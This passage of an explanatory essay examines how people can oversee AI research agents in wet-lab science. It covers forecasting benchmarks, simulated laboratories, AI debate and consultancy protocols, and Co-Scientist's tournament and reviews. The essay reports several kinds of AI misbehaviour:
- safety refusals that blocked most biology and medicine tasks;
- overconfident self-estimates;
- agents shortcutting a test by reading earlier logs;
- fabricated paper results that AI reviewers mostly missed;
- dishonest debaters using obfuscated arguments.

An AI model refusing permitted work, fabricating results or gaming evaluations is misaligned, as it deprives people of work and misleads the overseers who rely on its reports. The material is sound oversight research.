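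Scannell and Bosley's explanation centres on predictive validity, which is how well a test's result correlates with what later happens in patients. They built a mathematical model of drug candidates passing through a series of imperfect tests. They found that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates a laboratory can test.

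A simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose that test scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of r between them, and that a laboratory picks the candidate with the highest score out of N. On average, the true quality of that candidate, in standard deviations above the mean, is

quality = r × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average highest score among N candidates. It grows very slowly, from about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates to 3.85 for 10,000. With r at 0.4, the laboratory's pick is 1.30 standard deviations above average if it tests 1,000 candidates and 1.54 if it tests 10,000. Testing only 1,000 candidates with r at 0.5 raises the pick to 1.62, so a modest improvement in the test helps more than running ten times as many experiments.

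In this example, testing 100,000 candidates would give 1.75 and beat the better test, so the better test's advantage has limits. The advantage also depends on testing in a single stage. Laboratories can instead narrow the candidates with a cheap, crude test and choose among the rest with a better one, as Ginkgo did, which makes starting with many candidates more valuable.

The historical part of the argument is harder to establish. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the industry's tests have become less valid on average, partly because good tests lead to good treatments and researchers then move on to diseases that have no good test. That is plausible, but regulators also now demand more evidence, and a new drug has to compete with better existing ones. Either change would raise costs even if the tests had stayed as good.

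People overseeing an agent usually do not know the predictive validity of a quick test. To estimate it, a laboratory has to run the slow, expensive test on a range of candidates, including some that did badly on the quick one. Ginkgo's published comparison covers only six of its best recipes, whose yields in tubes were all between 2.75 and 3.04 grams per litre. The comparison shows that tests in small wells can rank recipes in the wrong order, but it is not enough to estimate how well they predicted tube results for the other 29,521 recipes, or how many better recipes the screen rejected.

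## Can a prediction or simulation stand in for the experiment?

Results from Ginkgo's small wells were an imperfect guide to results in its tubes, and each reading still took most of a day and used up reagents. An AI model can forecast a result in minutes or hours without using any reagents. If the forecasts were good and the model could flag the unreliable ones, a laboratory could skip many tests and spend its time on the doubtful cases. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in machine-learning research, makes this argument for computer experiments: a researcher who can accurately predict a result does not need to run the experiment. Skipping those experiments saves computing time, but in a wet lab the same approach could save weeks.

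### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Suppose four reaction conditions give yields of 20, 35, 60 and 80%, and a model predicts 40, 55, 75 and 95%. The predictions are inaccurate, each at least 15 points too high, but they rank the four conditions correctly. A chemist who only wants to know which condition to try first can rely on them, but one who needs a yield above 70% would wrongly accept the third condition.

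A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its predictions turn out true. If it gives fifty predictions an 80% chance of being right, about forty of them should be. A model that is right only one time in five can still be useful if its stated confidence shows which predictions are likely to be right. Calibration matters a lot when an overseer is deciding whether to skip an experiment, because the decision depends on one particular prediction, and the model's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether that prediction is right.

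### Experts could tell what was predictable

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, April 2026) tested 15 language models on 405 questions about the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists wrote the questions from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025, to keep the answers out of the models' training data. The models could not search the web. Some questions were multiple choice. Others required a number, which had to fall within a range that experts considered acceptable, or a written prediction, which another language model graded against an expert's checklist.

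The models got 14–26% of the questions right, and a separate group of human experts, answering questions in their own subfields, got about 20%. Both scores are low. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options made up 40% of the benchmark, so a model that guessed on those and missed everything else would score about 10–13%, if each had one correct option.

The experts were much better than the models at judging when their own predictions would be right. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no more informative.

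Sehwag and colleagues found that models, too, did better on the questions that experts had rated as more predictable. So a laboratory might get more useful forecasts from a model if a specialist chose the questions than if the model rated its own answers.

Even the experts' predictions could not have replaced many experiments. If the experts were 80% accurate on the questions with the top rating and at least 5% accurate on the rest, the top-rated questions made up at most about a fifth of the total, because a larger share would have raised overall accuracy above 20%. Skipping the experiments for those questions would also have meant accepting a wrong prediction for one in five of them.

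Newer models have superseded all the models in this test. It covered OpenAI's o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro; Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B; Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 235B; and DeepSeek V3. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *SciPredict* page ranks Gemini 3 Pro first, at 25.3%, and includes none of the newer models.

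Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on unpublished reactions from their company's laboratory. The models had to predict whether each reaction would work, across eight classes of reaction with 40 successes and 40 failures in each. A simple statistical model trained on the company's past results beat the best language model in seven of the eight classes. More reasoning didn't significantly improve the language models' predictions, and most models outside the Claude family were too optimistic.

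The comparison was uneven because only the statistical model was trained on that laboratory's data. But a laboratory choosing a forecasting tool faces the same choice, and its own records, including failures, may be more useful than a larger language model. Excessive optimism is a particular problem in a model meant to reduce the number of experiments, because each false "yes" leads the laboratory to run another reaction that fails.

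### Ranking experiments with hidden answers

The models in both of these tests answered without the tools a scientist would use. In *Science Prediction Universe*, published in November 2026, Tu, Liu and colleagues gave agents up to eight hours per task, web access, a graphics processor and any scientific software they chose to install. The researchers tested twelve recent models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of thirteen configurations.

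In each task, the agent reads descriptions of a set of experiments and ranks them by a measured result, such as yield or conductivity. A hundred public tasks come from 85 recent papers in *Nature* and related journals, and another 16 come from unpublished experiments by partner laboratories. The measured values are stored in a separate computing environment that the agent can't access, and a program compares the agent's ranking with the real one only after the agent has finished.

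Because the answers to the public tasks have been published, Tu and colleagues removed identifying names, forbade agents to look up the original study, and searched the records of every run for signs that they had done so. They flagged 110 of 1,300 public runs, but no configuration scored significantly higher in its flagged runs. The unpublished tasks are a stronger safeguard because agents could not have found the answers by searching.

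The score is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of experiments and d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured rank. A perfect order scores 1, a reversed order scores −1, and random orders average 0. Suppose five catalysts have true ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best, and an agent ranks them 3, 2, 1, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. The agent has separated the top two from the bottom three but reversed the order within each group, so it has chosen the wrong catalyst as the best.

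That is slightly better than the best average on the public tasks, 0.478. The table shows the five highest averages and the lowest.

| Configuration | Public tasks scored, out of 100 | Safety refusals | Adjusted rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 56 | 0.478 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0 | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 1 | 0.424 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 69 | 0.421 |
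| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0 | 0.409 |
| Qwen3.8 | 98 | 0 | 0.227 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have few scores because Anthropic's filter for biological risk stopped most of their runs. Both refused every medicine task and most of the biology and chemistry tasks, so their averages mainly reflect materials science. Tu and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks each configuration completed, but no adjustment can show how Opus 5.5 would have done on the medicine tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 0.431 is a better guide to the performance a laboratory could expect across all four fields. For a medical laboratory, the refusals matter more than the ranking because neither Claude model would give it a forecast.

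In the median run, the agent put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents picked the best experiment in a group 25–45% of the time, depending on the configuration, versus 16% for random choice.

These scores probably understate how well agents would do on everyday experiments. Tu and colleagues left out comparisons in which the result simply rises or falls with one quantity, and they chose most of the public tasks partly for difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. They did not use any model's scores to choose the unpublished tasks, but average scores on those tasks were no better, at 0.21 to 0.41 for the configurations with at least nine scored tasks.

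More computation didn't detectably improve scores. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.8 times as long as at medium effort and scored slightly lower. The difference in score is within the noise, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.03. Runs with more web searches or longer calculations also didn't score detectably higher across the benchmark.

The runs on one task suggest why. Agents had to rank eight light-emitting molecules by how efficiently they fluoresce, and all thirteen configurations spent between 4.7 and 8 hours on quantum-chemical calculations. The five that ranked the molecules by how they lose energy without emitting light scored 0.55 to 0.88. Four that ranked mainly by the strength of the light-emitting transition scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Their simulations calculated a real property of the molecules, but not the one that decided the result, so running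 them longer would only have made the value of the wrong property more precise.

An overseer can't easily tell which case applies. For one set of unpublished tasks, a laboratory measured two properties of battery electrolytes. All thirteen agent configurations ranked the solutions well by conductivity, scoring 0.89 to 0.95. When they ranked the same kind of solution by the voltage range it can withstand, the twelve configurations that received a score got between −0.55 and 0.07. An overseer who trusted the agents on voltage because they did well on conductivity could have done worse than by choosing at random.

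The agents' own estimates were poor predictors of their results. In 63 reports, all from runs in Anthropic's Claude Code software, the agent stated the correlation it expected to achieve. The median expectation was 0.61 and the median result was 0.49, and the agents that expected to do well did hardly any better than the others. These models are much newer than those in SciPredict, so the calibration problem seems to have persisted through several generations of models.

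### Agreement between models is weak evidence

When no experimental result is available, people may check a model's prediction by seeing whether models from other companies agree. Tu and colleagues could test whether such agreement is a sign that the prediction is right, because they had up to thirteen predicted rankings for each task as well as the measured one.

The configurations' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. They agreed more with one another than with the measurements on 81 of the 100 public tasks. In one cancer-biology task, the rankings from eleven configurations correlated at 0.90 with one another and at an average of 0.27 with the measurements.

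Shared assumptions explain at least part of this. When experiments differ in temperature, concentration or another numerical setting, agents tend to assume that the result rises or falls steadily with it. In groups where such a setting varied, a quarter of the agents' rankings followed it almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings. In a task about copper-gold electrodes, seven configurations ranked the alloys by the proportion of the metals, and four submitted the exact reverse. The measured order was almost unrelated to the proportion, so both groups scored about zero. One configuration, running GLM-5.3, calculated reaction energies for each alloy and accepted an irregular pattern. Its answer scored 0.54, the highest in the task, but a majority vote would have rejected it.

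Studies using questions with known answers support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, at least roughly twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

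Asking the same model repeatedly is no safer. Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed runs in which older models answered each hard science question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

The value of a second opinion depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose that one in five of an agent's candidates works, and that a model approves 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad ones. A candidate with one approval has a 50% chance of working. If a second model is equally good and its errors are independent, its approval raises the chance to 80%. But if the second model approves 80% of the bad candidates that the first approved, and 90% of the good ones, its approval raises the chance only to about 53%.

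Agreement still has some value. Tu and colleagues found that configurations did better on the tasks where they agreed more. Averaging all the rankings gave a consensus that scored 0.081 higher than the average submission and did better on 73 of the 100 tasks. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models but keeps those they share. A laboratory can reasonably pool several models to get a better ranking, but it shouldn't count their agreement as independent replication. Shared errors also limit what panels of AI reviewers can add, especially if the reviewers and the agent come from the same few model families.

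### Laboratories that exist only in software

Instead of predicting one real result, a simulation can replace the whole laboratory. An agent can then run as many experiments as it likes and see each result at once. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built a benchmark of this kind, which it described in June 2026 in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*

It has five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules, deliberately unlike those on Earth, so remembering textbook science doesn't help. A group of agents called Albert works in each world with three to six simulated instruments. One agent proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment. They repeat this for up to 24 hours and then submit a theory.

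Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world when it ran on GPT-5.5, but only two when it ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, it found every rule with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores are out of date, but they still counter the objection that a language model can only repeat rules it has seen before.

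ARIA's scoring is more generous than a real laboratory could be. It counts only the best of three runs in each world, whereas someone with three different theories about a real material would need further experiments to learn which was best. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) also explain in *An AI Scientist Benchmark* that the scoring does not penalize wrong rules. A theory with three true rules and two false ones scores the same as one with only the three true rules, yet an overseer would have to test all five to find the false ones.

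ARIA's other test is closer to ordinary laboratory work. The agent adjusts 40 ingredients of an imaginary alloy, receives noisy measurements of properties such as hardness, and loses points for each experiment after the first 15. The final score uses the alloy's true properties, so trusting one lucky reading lowers the score. When Albert could write its own code, it used about 159 experiments per attempt with Gemini 3.1 and about 35 with GPT-5.4, and the Gemini version found better alloys on average. Because the experiments were simulated, the extra ones only reduced the score and used computing time. If each experiment took two weeks and the agent needed every result before choosing the next, 159 experiments would take about six years and 35 would take sixteen months.

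ARIA states that these worlds are not real wet labs. A virtual alloy has only the properties that somebody programmed into it, so an agent can learn all the program's rules without learning anything about steel. Real materials also behave in ways that nobody thought to include, as the dense dye did in Google's robot study.

Simulated laboratories are still useful for learning how an agent behaves before it uses up real samples. In ARIA's early runs, some agents read the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha treated this as a fault in the test's design and separated the runs. Discovering the same habit in a wet lab, after months of supposedly independent experiments, would have been much more expensive.

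### What an imperfect ranking is worth

Predictions with a correlation of only 0.43 can still save a lot of laboratory work when there are far more candidates than tests. Suppose a laboratory can test five of 500 candidates. For illustration, suppose also that GPT-6 Astra's average correlation of 0.43 holds for this list, that predictions and true quality both follow a bell curve, and that the tests are exact. If the laboratory tests five at random, the best of them will on average be 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. If it tests the five with the highest predictions, the best will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations better. Random testing would take about 40 experiments to match that.

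The same ranking would be useless for certifying any of the five. Each would have only about a 9% chance of being among the best five in the list, though that is nine times the chance of a random pick. A laboratory that announced all five as winners without testing them would usually be wrong about at least four.

The saving also depends on the property being predicted. Correlations on the public tasks, averaged over the configurations, ranged from −0.16 to 0.70. Where the correlation is negative, testing the top-ranked candidates is worse than choosing at random, and only results from some low-ranked candidates would reveal this. If the agent that ranks the candidates also designed them, the ranking may add less than the 0.43 correlation suggests, because the agent has already used much of the same judgement in designing them.

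The evidence therefore supports using predictions to decide what to test first, and perhaps to postpone candidates that look poor. Postponing is safer than rejecting because a good candidate ranked low can still be tested if early results show that the ranking was wrong. The evidence does not support treating a prediction as a result. A claim that rests only on a prediction is still a computational candidate, even if the prediction was made with high confidence.

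## Can debate or AI review judge a claim before the result is in?

A forecast gives an overseer a number or a ranking, often with reasons. Someone who could not have ranked the candidates will usually struggle to judge the reasons too. One possible remedy is to have one AI model argue for a claim, another look for flaws in it, and a person or a weaker but trusted model act as judge. This takes minutes or hours, so it can finish long before a cell culture does.

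### Consultancy, debate and critique

In consultancy, one AI model argues for an answer, and a less knowledgeable judge questions the model before accepting or rejecting it. Objections come up only if the judge thinks of them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that people deciding whether to accept a model's answer are often already in the judge's position.

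In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. Each makes an opening argument, then reads the other's and replies. After a fixed number of turns, a judge picks an answer. Neither model can change sides, so each has a reason to point out every weakness it can find in the other's case.

In critique, which is looser than debate, one model lists the faults in a piece of work and the judge checks the list. The critic doesn't need an answer of its own, so critique suits experimental plans and draft papers, where there may be no single opposing position. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that critiques written by models help people find flaws they would otherwise miss.

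### A debate about an invented drug target

Suppose an agent proposes that blocking an enzyme called E7 will reduce scarring in diseased kidneys. (The enzyme and the evidence are invented.) The agent cites three findings: scarred kidneys contain more E7 than healthy ones, mice born without the E7 gene scar less after an injury, and an existing drug blocks E7 in a test tube.

A judge who heard only this might well be convinced. In a debate, the opponent first argues that the high level of E7 could be a result of scarring rather than its cause. The proposer replies that in the mice, the loss of the gene came first. This is a good answer, and the judge can check it in the published study. The opponent then points out that these mice lacked E7 from birth, so their kidneys may have developed differently, while a patient would get the drug only after scarring had begun. The proposer says the drug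 should still work because E7 stays active in scarred tissue. The opponent says that by then other enzymes will have taken over its function.

The two sides now disagree about whether blocking E7 after scarring has started reduces the scarring, which nobody has measured. Each earlier exchange pointed the judge to existing evidence. From here on, the debaters can only give reasons for expecting one result or the other, and the judge has to choose the more convincing forecast. The debate was still useful because it showed that a claim that seemed to be supported by three findings depends on one open question.

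### The theoretical case for debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to oversee AI. The central idea is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an honest opponent has to expose only one bad step to defeat a liar's argument (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*).

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate protocol from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem takes. In the protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, one debater goes through a long computation and reports an estimate for each step. The other either lets the step pass or stops the debate and disputes it. The judge checks only the disputed step, and whoever was right about it wins. This lets a judge supervise a computation they could never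 redo in full.

Some steps are questions to an outside source, which theorists call an oracle. Holland and colleagues give human judgement, search results and "sensor observations" as examples. If the debaters dispute such a step, the judge queries the source repeatedly and compares the average with the reported estimate. The number of queries is

r = 192 d² log 100

Here d is 150K, rounded up, and K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small errors in the steps. For example, if K is 1 and the logarithm is to base two, r is about 29 million. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than practice requires. But the theory assumes that once the debaters have isolated a disputed fact about the world, someone can look it up, which for E7 means doing the experiment.

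Zhang and colleagues set a similar condition for a person questioning a single model. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. In their example, a conference schedule has to meet J requirements, and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records. If the schedule breaks a requirement, each check has at least a 1/J chance of catching it. With 20 requirements and one broken, ten such checks would miss it about 60% of the time, and 45 checks about 10%. Questions that only ask for clarification can guide later checks but don't count as evidence. In the E7 debate, the judge can check the mouse study against a record, but there is no record of what the drug does to scarred kidneys.

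### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate also assumes that the honest side can find the false step. An obfuscated argument reaches a wrong conclusion through so many steps that neither side can pinpoint the flaw. The dishonest debater can use one without knowing where the flaw is. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false and still have nothing specific to show the judge. If one of 200 steps is false and the honest debater has to guess which, the guess will be wrong 99.5% of the time, and the judge will find no error in the chosen step.

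*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a way around this problem. The prover breaks the claim into smaller ones. The estimator judges how likely each is to be true, without having to say which is false. The prover then has to identify a wrong estimate, and the debate continues on that point. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is will have trouble identifying one.

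The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover, even if the argument is obfuscated. It also proves that an honest prover can always win, but only if it can find at least one stable way to break the claim into solvable parts. A breakdown is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the parts barely affect the conclusion.

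Many arguments are unstable, meaning that a small change in how likely each step is can change the verdict. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all holding. If every step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. Nobody could reliably tell 99% from 100% for every step. A stable argument might have five independent lines of evidence, any three of which would be enough. If each line is 90% likely to be sound, the conclusion is 99% likely, and at 85% it is still 97% likely.

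Without stability, a true claim can lose the debate, although false ones still lose on average. A laboratory might tolerate that if losing only delayed a test. The requirement that the parts be solvable is a bigger obstacle. Prover-estimator debate deals with arguments too large to search, and more computation can help with those. But neither debater can work out what happens when someone blocks E7 in a scarred kidney, however much computation they have.

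### How judges have done in experiments

In many early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. For comparison, the researchers used consultants who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues report that human and AI judges were less accurate with these consultants than with two debaters. With human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

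Those results somewhat overstate debate's advantage, because they compare it with consulting a model that is wrong half the time, which few people would do. In a variant called open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that even a simple version of open consultancy was hard to beat reliably, both in their own work and in an earlier study with AI judges. Debate also loses much of its advantage when the judge can read the same material as the debaters. Jiang and colleagues write that it can then do worse than having the judge answer the question without a debate.

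In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues published a more cooperative method called disagreement resolution. Two AI advisers start with different answers. At each turn, they identify the crux of their disagreement, which can be a premise, an inference or a smaller question. Each adviser then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. If they agree, the judge checks the shared answer. Otherwise, the judge chooses between the two answers. On three sets of expert-level questions (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam), weaker AI models acting as judges got 62.1% right with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The gain reached 27.5 percentage points under some conditions.

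The figure for debate is worse than it looks because the setup includes only cases where the advisers disagree and one of them is right. A judge who chose between their answers at random would score about 50%, so standard debate seems to have given these judges no help.

The better result for disagreement resolution may owe little to the judge either. In the theory that Jiang and colleagues set out, accuracy is roughly

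accuracy ≈ P(both advisers end up right) + q × P(they still disagree)

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side. Suppose, as an illustration, that the advisers agree on the right answer 40% of the time, agree on the wrong one 20% of the time and otherwise still disagree. A judge who guessed would then score 60%. When both advisers settle on the wrong answer, which the paper calls an "agreement trap", the judge nearly always goes along with it. The method also assumes that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model would undermine it as much as it would undermine debate.

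Another weakness of human judges is that they usually know the AI system's answer before they start to check it. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer hard two-choice questions on subjects in which they had no special knowledge. The participants gave their own estimates, talked to GPT-4 and then estimated again. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and its accuracy on these questions was 75%. Half of them first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers. These arguments helped when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but did not help overall.

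In a second study, participants checked long GPT-4 answers online, and one group also got the model's advice on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the finding was about people, and more accurate models give people more reason to defer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the "sandwiching" experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI assistant did better than the assistant alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have used their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone without anybody noticing a mistake in the model's reasoning, but it doesn't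 help when neither the person nor the model can answer correctly.

### Known answers and open questions

All these experiments used questions with known answers, since otherwise nobody could have scored the judges. An untested drug target differs from an exam question because the knowledge needed to answer the exam question already exists and one of the options is correct. Two debaters arguing over E7 might both be wrong, for instance if the drug reduces scarring only at doses that damage the kidney.

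The accuracy figures therefore don't apply to experimental questions, but some of the other findings probably do. People have no obvious reason to defer less to a confident model when the truth is unknown, and they can't learn from the experiment that they were wrong until the result is in. Debate should still expose a misquoted paper or a contradiction between two parts of a proposal, because the judge can check both immediately.

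### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist uses simulated debate to rank untested hypotheses. *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026) describes one of its agents as a virtual peer reviewer. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in a tournament, and other agents rewrite the promising ones and pass on what seems to win. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the system also brings in new information during the tournament.

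The tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, a kind of score first used for chess players. In the standard formula, the expected chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 300 points to every hypothesis would change nothing. A tournament among a hundred false hypotheses would still produce a winner with a high rating.

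Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, tracked the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses across 203 research goals. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten kept rising over ten equal parts of each run. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, the hypotheses also came to be rated above the "best guess" of the experts who had set the goals. But these ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament, and later hypotheses drew on feedback about which earlier ones had won, so some of the rise could reflect hypotheses that had become better at winning. Ding and colleagues warn that such a tournament can converge on ideas that persuade the AI judge but aren't true.

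The debates appear to make the ranking more consistent. Gottweis and colleagues compared versions of the system and found that a debate prompt improved the ranking and reduced positional bias, the tendency to favour a hypothesis because of where it appears in the comparison. They also had independent experts rate hypotheses for 11 problems without knowing which system had produced them, and the experts rated Co-Scientist's highest for novelty and impact. The expert ratings are better evidence than the Elo ratings because they come from outside the system, but they are still opinions about untested ideas.

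AI judges agree with experts much more in some studies than in others. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. Soundness matters most for deciding whether to believe a claim, but it was the quality on which the experts agreed least, and the only one on which the model agreed with them less than they agreed with one another.

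*Before the Action* (2026) compared an AI judge with experts on 1,500 pairs of hypotheses and ranked the competing systems by their wins under each. The two rankings put about 95% of pairs of systems in the same order overall, but only about 77% in biomedical science (calculated from the published Kendall correlations of 0.90 and 0.53, assuming no ties). Agreement about a single hypothesis may be lower, because each ranking combines many comparisons. *rTaste* (2026) cites less favourable studies, including one in which automated judges matched expert preferences little better than chance.

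### Do highly ranked hypotheses work in the laboratory?

To find out whether a tournament's ranking predicts experimental results, a laboratory would have to test hypotheses from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking under the same conditions. The evidence so far is less direct. Experts took part in all three laboratory projects that Gottweis and colleagues describe, so the results partly reflect human choices.

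In one of those projects, on liver scarring, Co-Scientist suggested three classes of drug, and Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two other targets with more support in the literature. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that two of Co-Scientist's three classes had promising effects in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown in a laboratory. Neither of Peltz's targets worked. That is encouraging, but if two of the five options were picked at random, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The comparison is also with targets chosen from the literature, so it does not show whether Co-Scientist's higher-ranked suggestions do better than its lower-ranked ones.

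Another project compared Co-Scientist's answer with an unpublished result. Researchers asked how certain virus-like genetic elements end up in many species of bacteria. Co-Scientist proposed that the elements interact with the tails of different viruses, which matched what the researchers had found in their own experiments. The comparison covered only one question, though, and the researchers had already identified it as worth asking.

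*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) tests ways of ranking hypotheses on published ones whose answers are known. A score calculated from the model's raw output values did better than asking the model for its judgement. But the model may have read about those hypotheses in training, so the ranking could partly reflect memory.

In *CytoCoScientist* (2026), an agent system for biological research, an LLM rates hypotheses by comparing them in pairs, and the top four in each round go on to be tested against patient data. The paper describes the rating only as a preference about what to test first, and it separately reports any predicted effect that turns out to run in the opposite direction.

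### Reviewing a paper and checking its records

In August 2026, Google published a larger blind review, but its experts judged finished papers instead of ranked hypotheses. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an extended version of Co-Scientist produce whole papers. Thirty experts wrote 450 reviews without knowing which system had produced each paper. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that there were 150 papers and gives the main results as follows.

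| Problem found | Co-Scientist with checking modules | Co-Scientist without them | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated main results | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| Completely fabricated data | 0% | Not given | 44% |
| Content close to plagiarism | 16% | Not given | 60% |

One of the modules checks the numbers in a paper against the logs of the code that was supposed to produce them, and removes claims that don't match. The developers also penalised fabrication and plagiarism in the system's reward. The comparison doesn't show whether the module or the penalties helped more. Even with both, some papers reported results selectively or described methods that differed from the code.

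An AI reviewer that reads only the paper may miss most fabrications. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit of AI-generated papers in which 21.2% of claims were fabricated and AI reviewers missed 86.2% of them. If an editor had deleted only the fabricated claims that the reviewers caught, 18.8% of the remaining claims would still have been fabricated.

AI reviewers do better at finding weaknesses in real papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review for nearly half the papers. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than people, but more of their points were wrong or unclear, so someone has to check each criticism before acting on it.

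An AI judge's scores can also diverge from expert opinion when a system searches for high scores. Google's Co-Scientist designed a medical question-answering system that beat six leading models on automated benchmarks. TechFeed reports that when three physicians compared its answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, without knowing which was which, it was significantly better in only one of nine categories, lower risk of harmful answers. The automated grader's scores generally correlated poorly with the physicians'.

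### What argument can't supply, and what it can find

The main objection to using debate to judge experimental claims is that it adds no measurements. At best, it brings a judge to the conclusion that all the existing evidence supports. Suppose a confident proposal has led the judge to give the drug E7 a 90% chance of working, when the evidence supports only 60%. A perfect debate would improve the judge's estimate by bringing it down to 60%, but could go no further. An experiment that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the drug works, would then move the estimate to about 93% if the result is positive and 14% if it is negative.

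This objection seems correct, so debate can't replace the experiment. But some claims contradict published data or depend on a misread paper, and a debate can expose those without any new measurement. For other claims, a debate can identify which measurement would help settle the dispute. In this case, it would help to give the drug to samples of human kidney tissue that are already scarred, because the debaters expect different results. They both already expect E7 to be high in scarred kidneys, so measuring it in another 200 patients would not help. If the proposer puts the chance of reduced scarring at 80% and the opponent puts it at 20%, a positive result would raise a judge's confidence in the proposer's claim from 50% to 80%.

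In an example with real data from the DISCERN benchmark, Huang and colleagues describe two models that proposed different but valid hypotheses about chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. When criticized, both models narrowed their claims and proposed an experiment to distinguish between explanations. One suggested testing whether two kinds of mark occur together at the same place on the DNA. The existing data could support more than one hypothesis, so further argument over the same data might never have distinguished between them.

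A debate can find such an experiment only if the models disagree about the right thing. Models from different companies often share mistakes, and if both debaters wrongly believe that E7 stays active in scarred tissue, neither will dispute it. King recommends building systems with different training data, starting assumptions and search methods, so that they produce different hypotheses. He also argues for keeping the process of generating hypotheses separate from the process of accepting them, because fluent scientific language is only weakly connected to truth.

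## Can people oversee the research process while they wait for the result?

A debate starts from a finished claim. People can also examine how an agent reached that claim by looking at the papers it read, the code it ran and the ideas it dropped, and they can review what it plans to have a robot do next. Most of this material is available weeks before the assay result.

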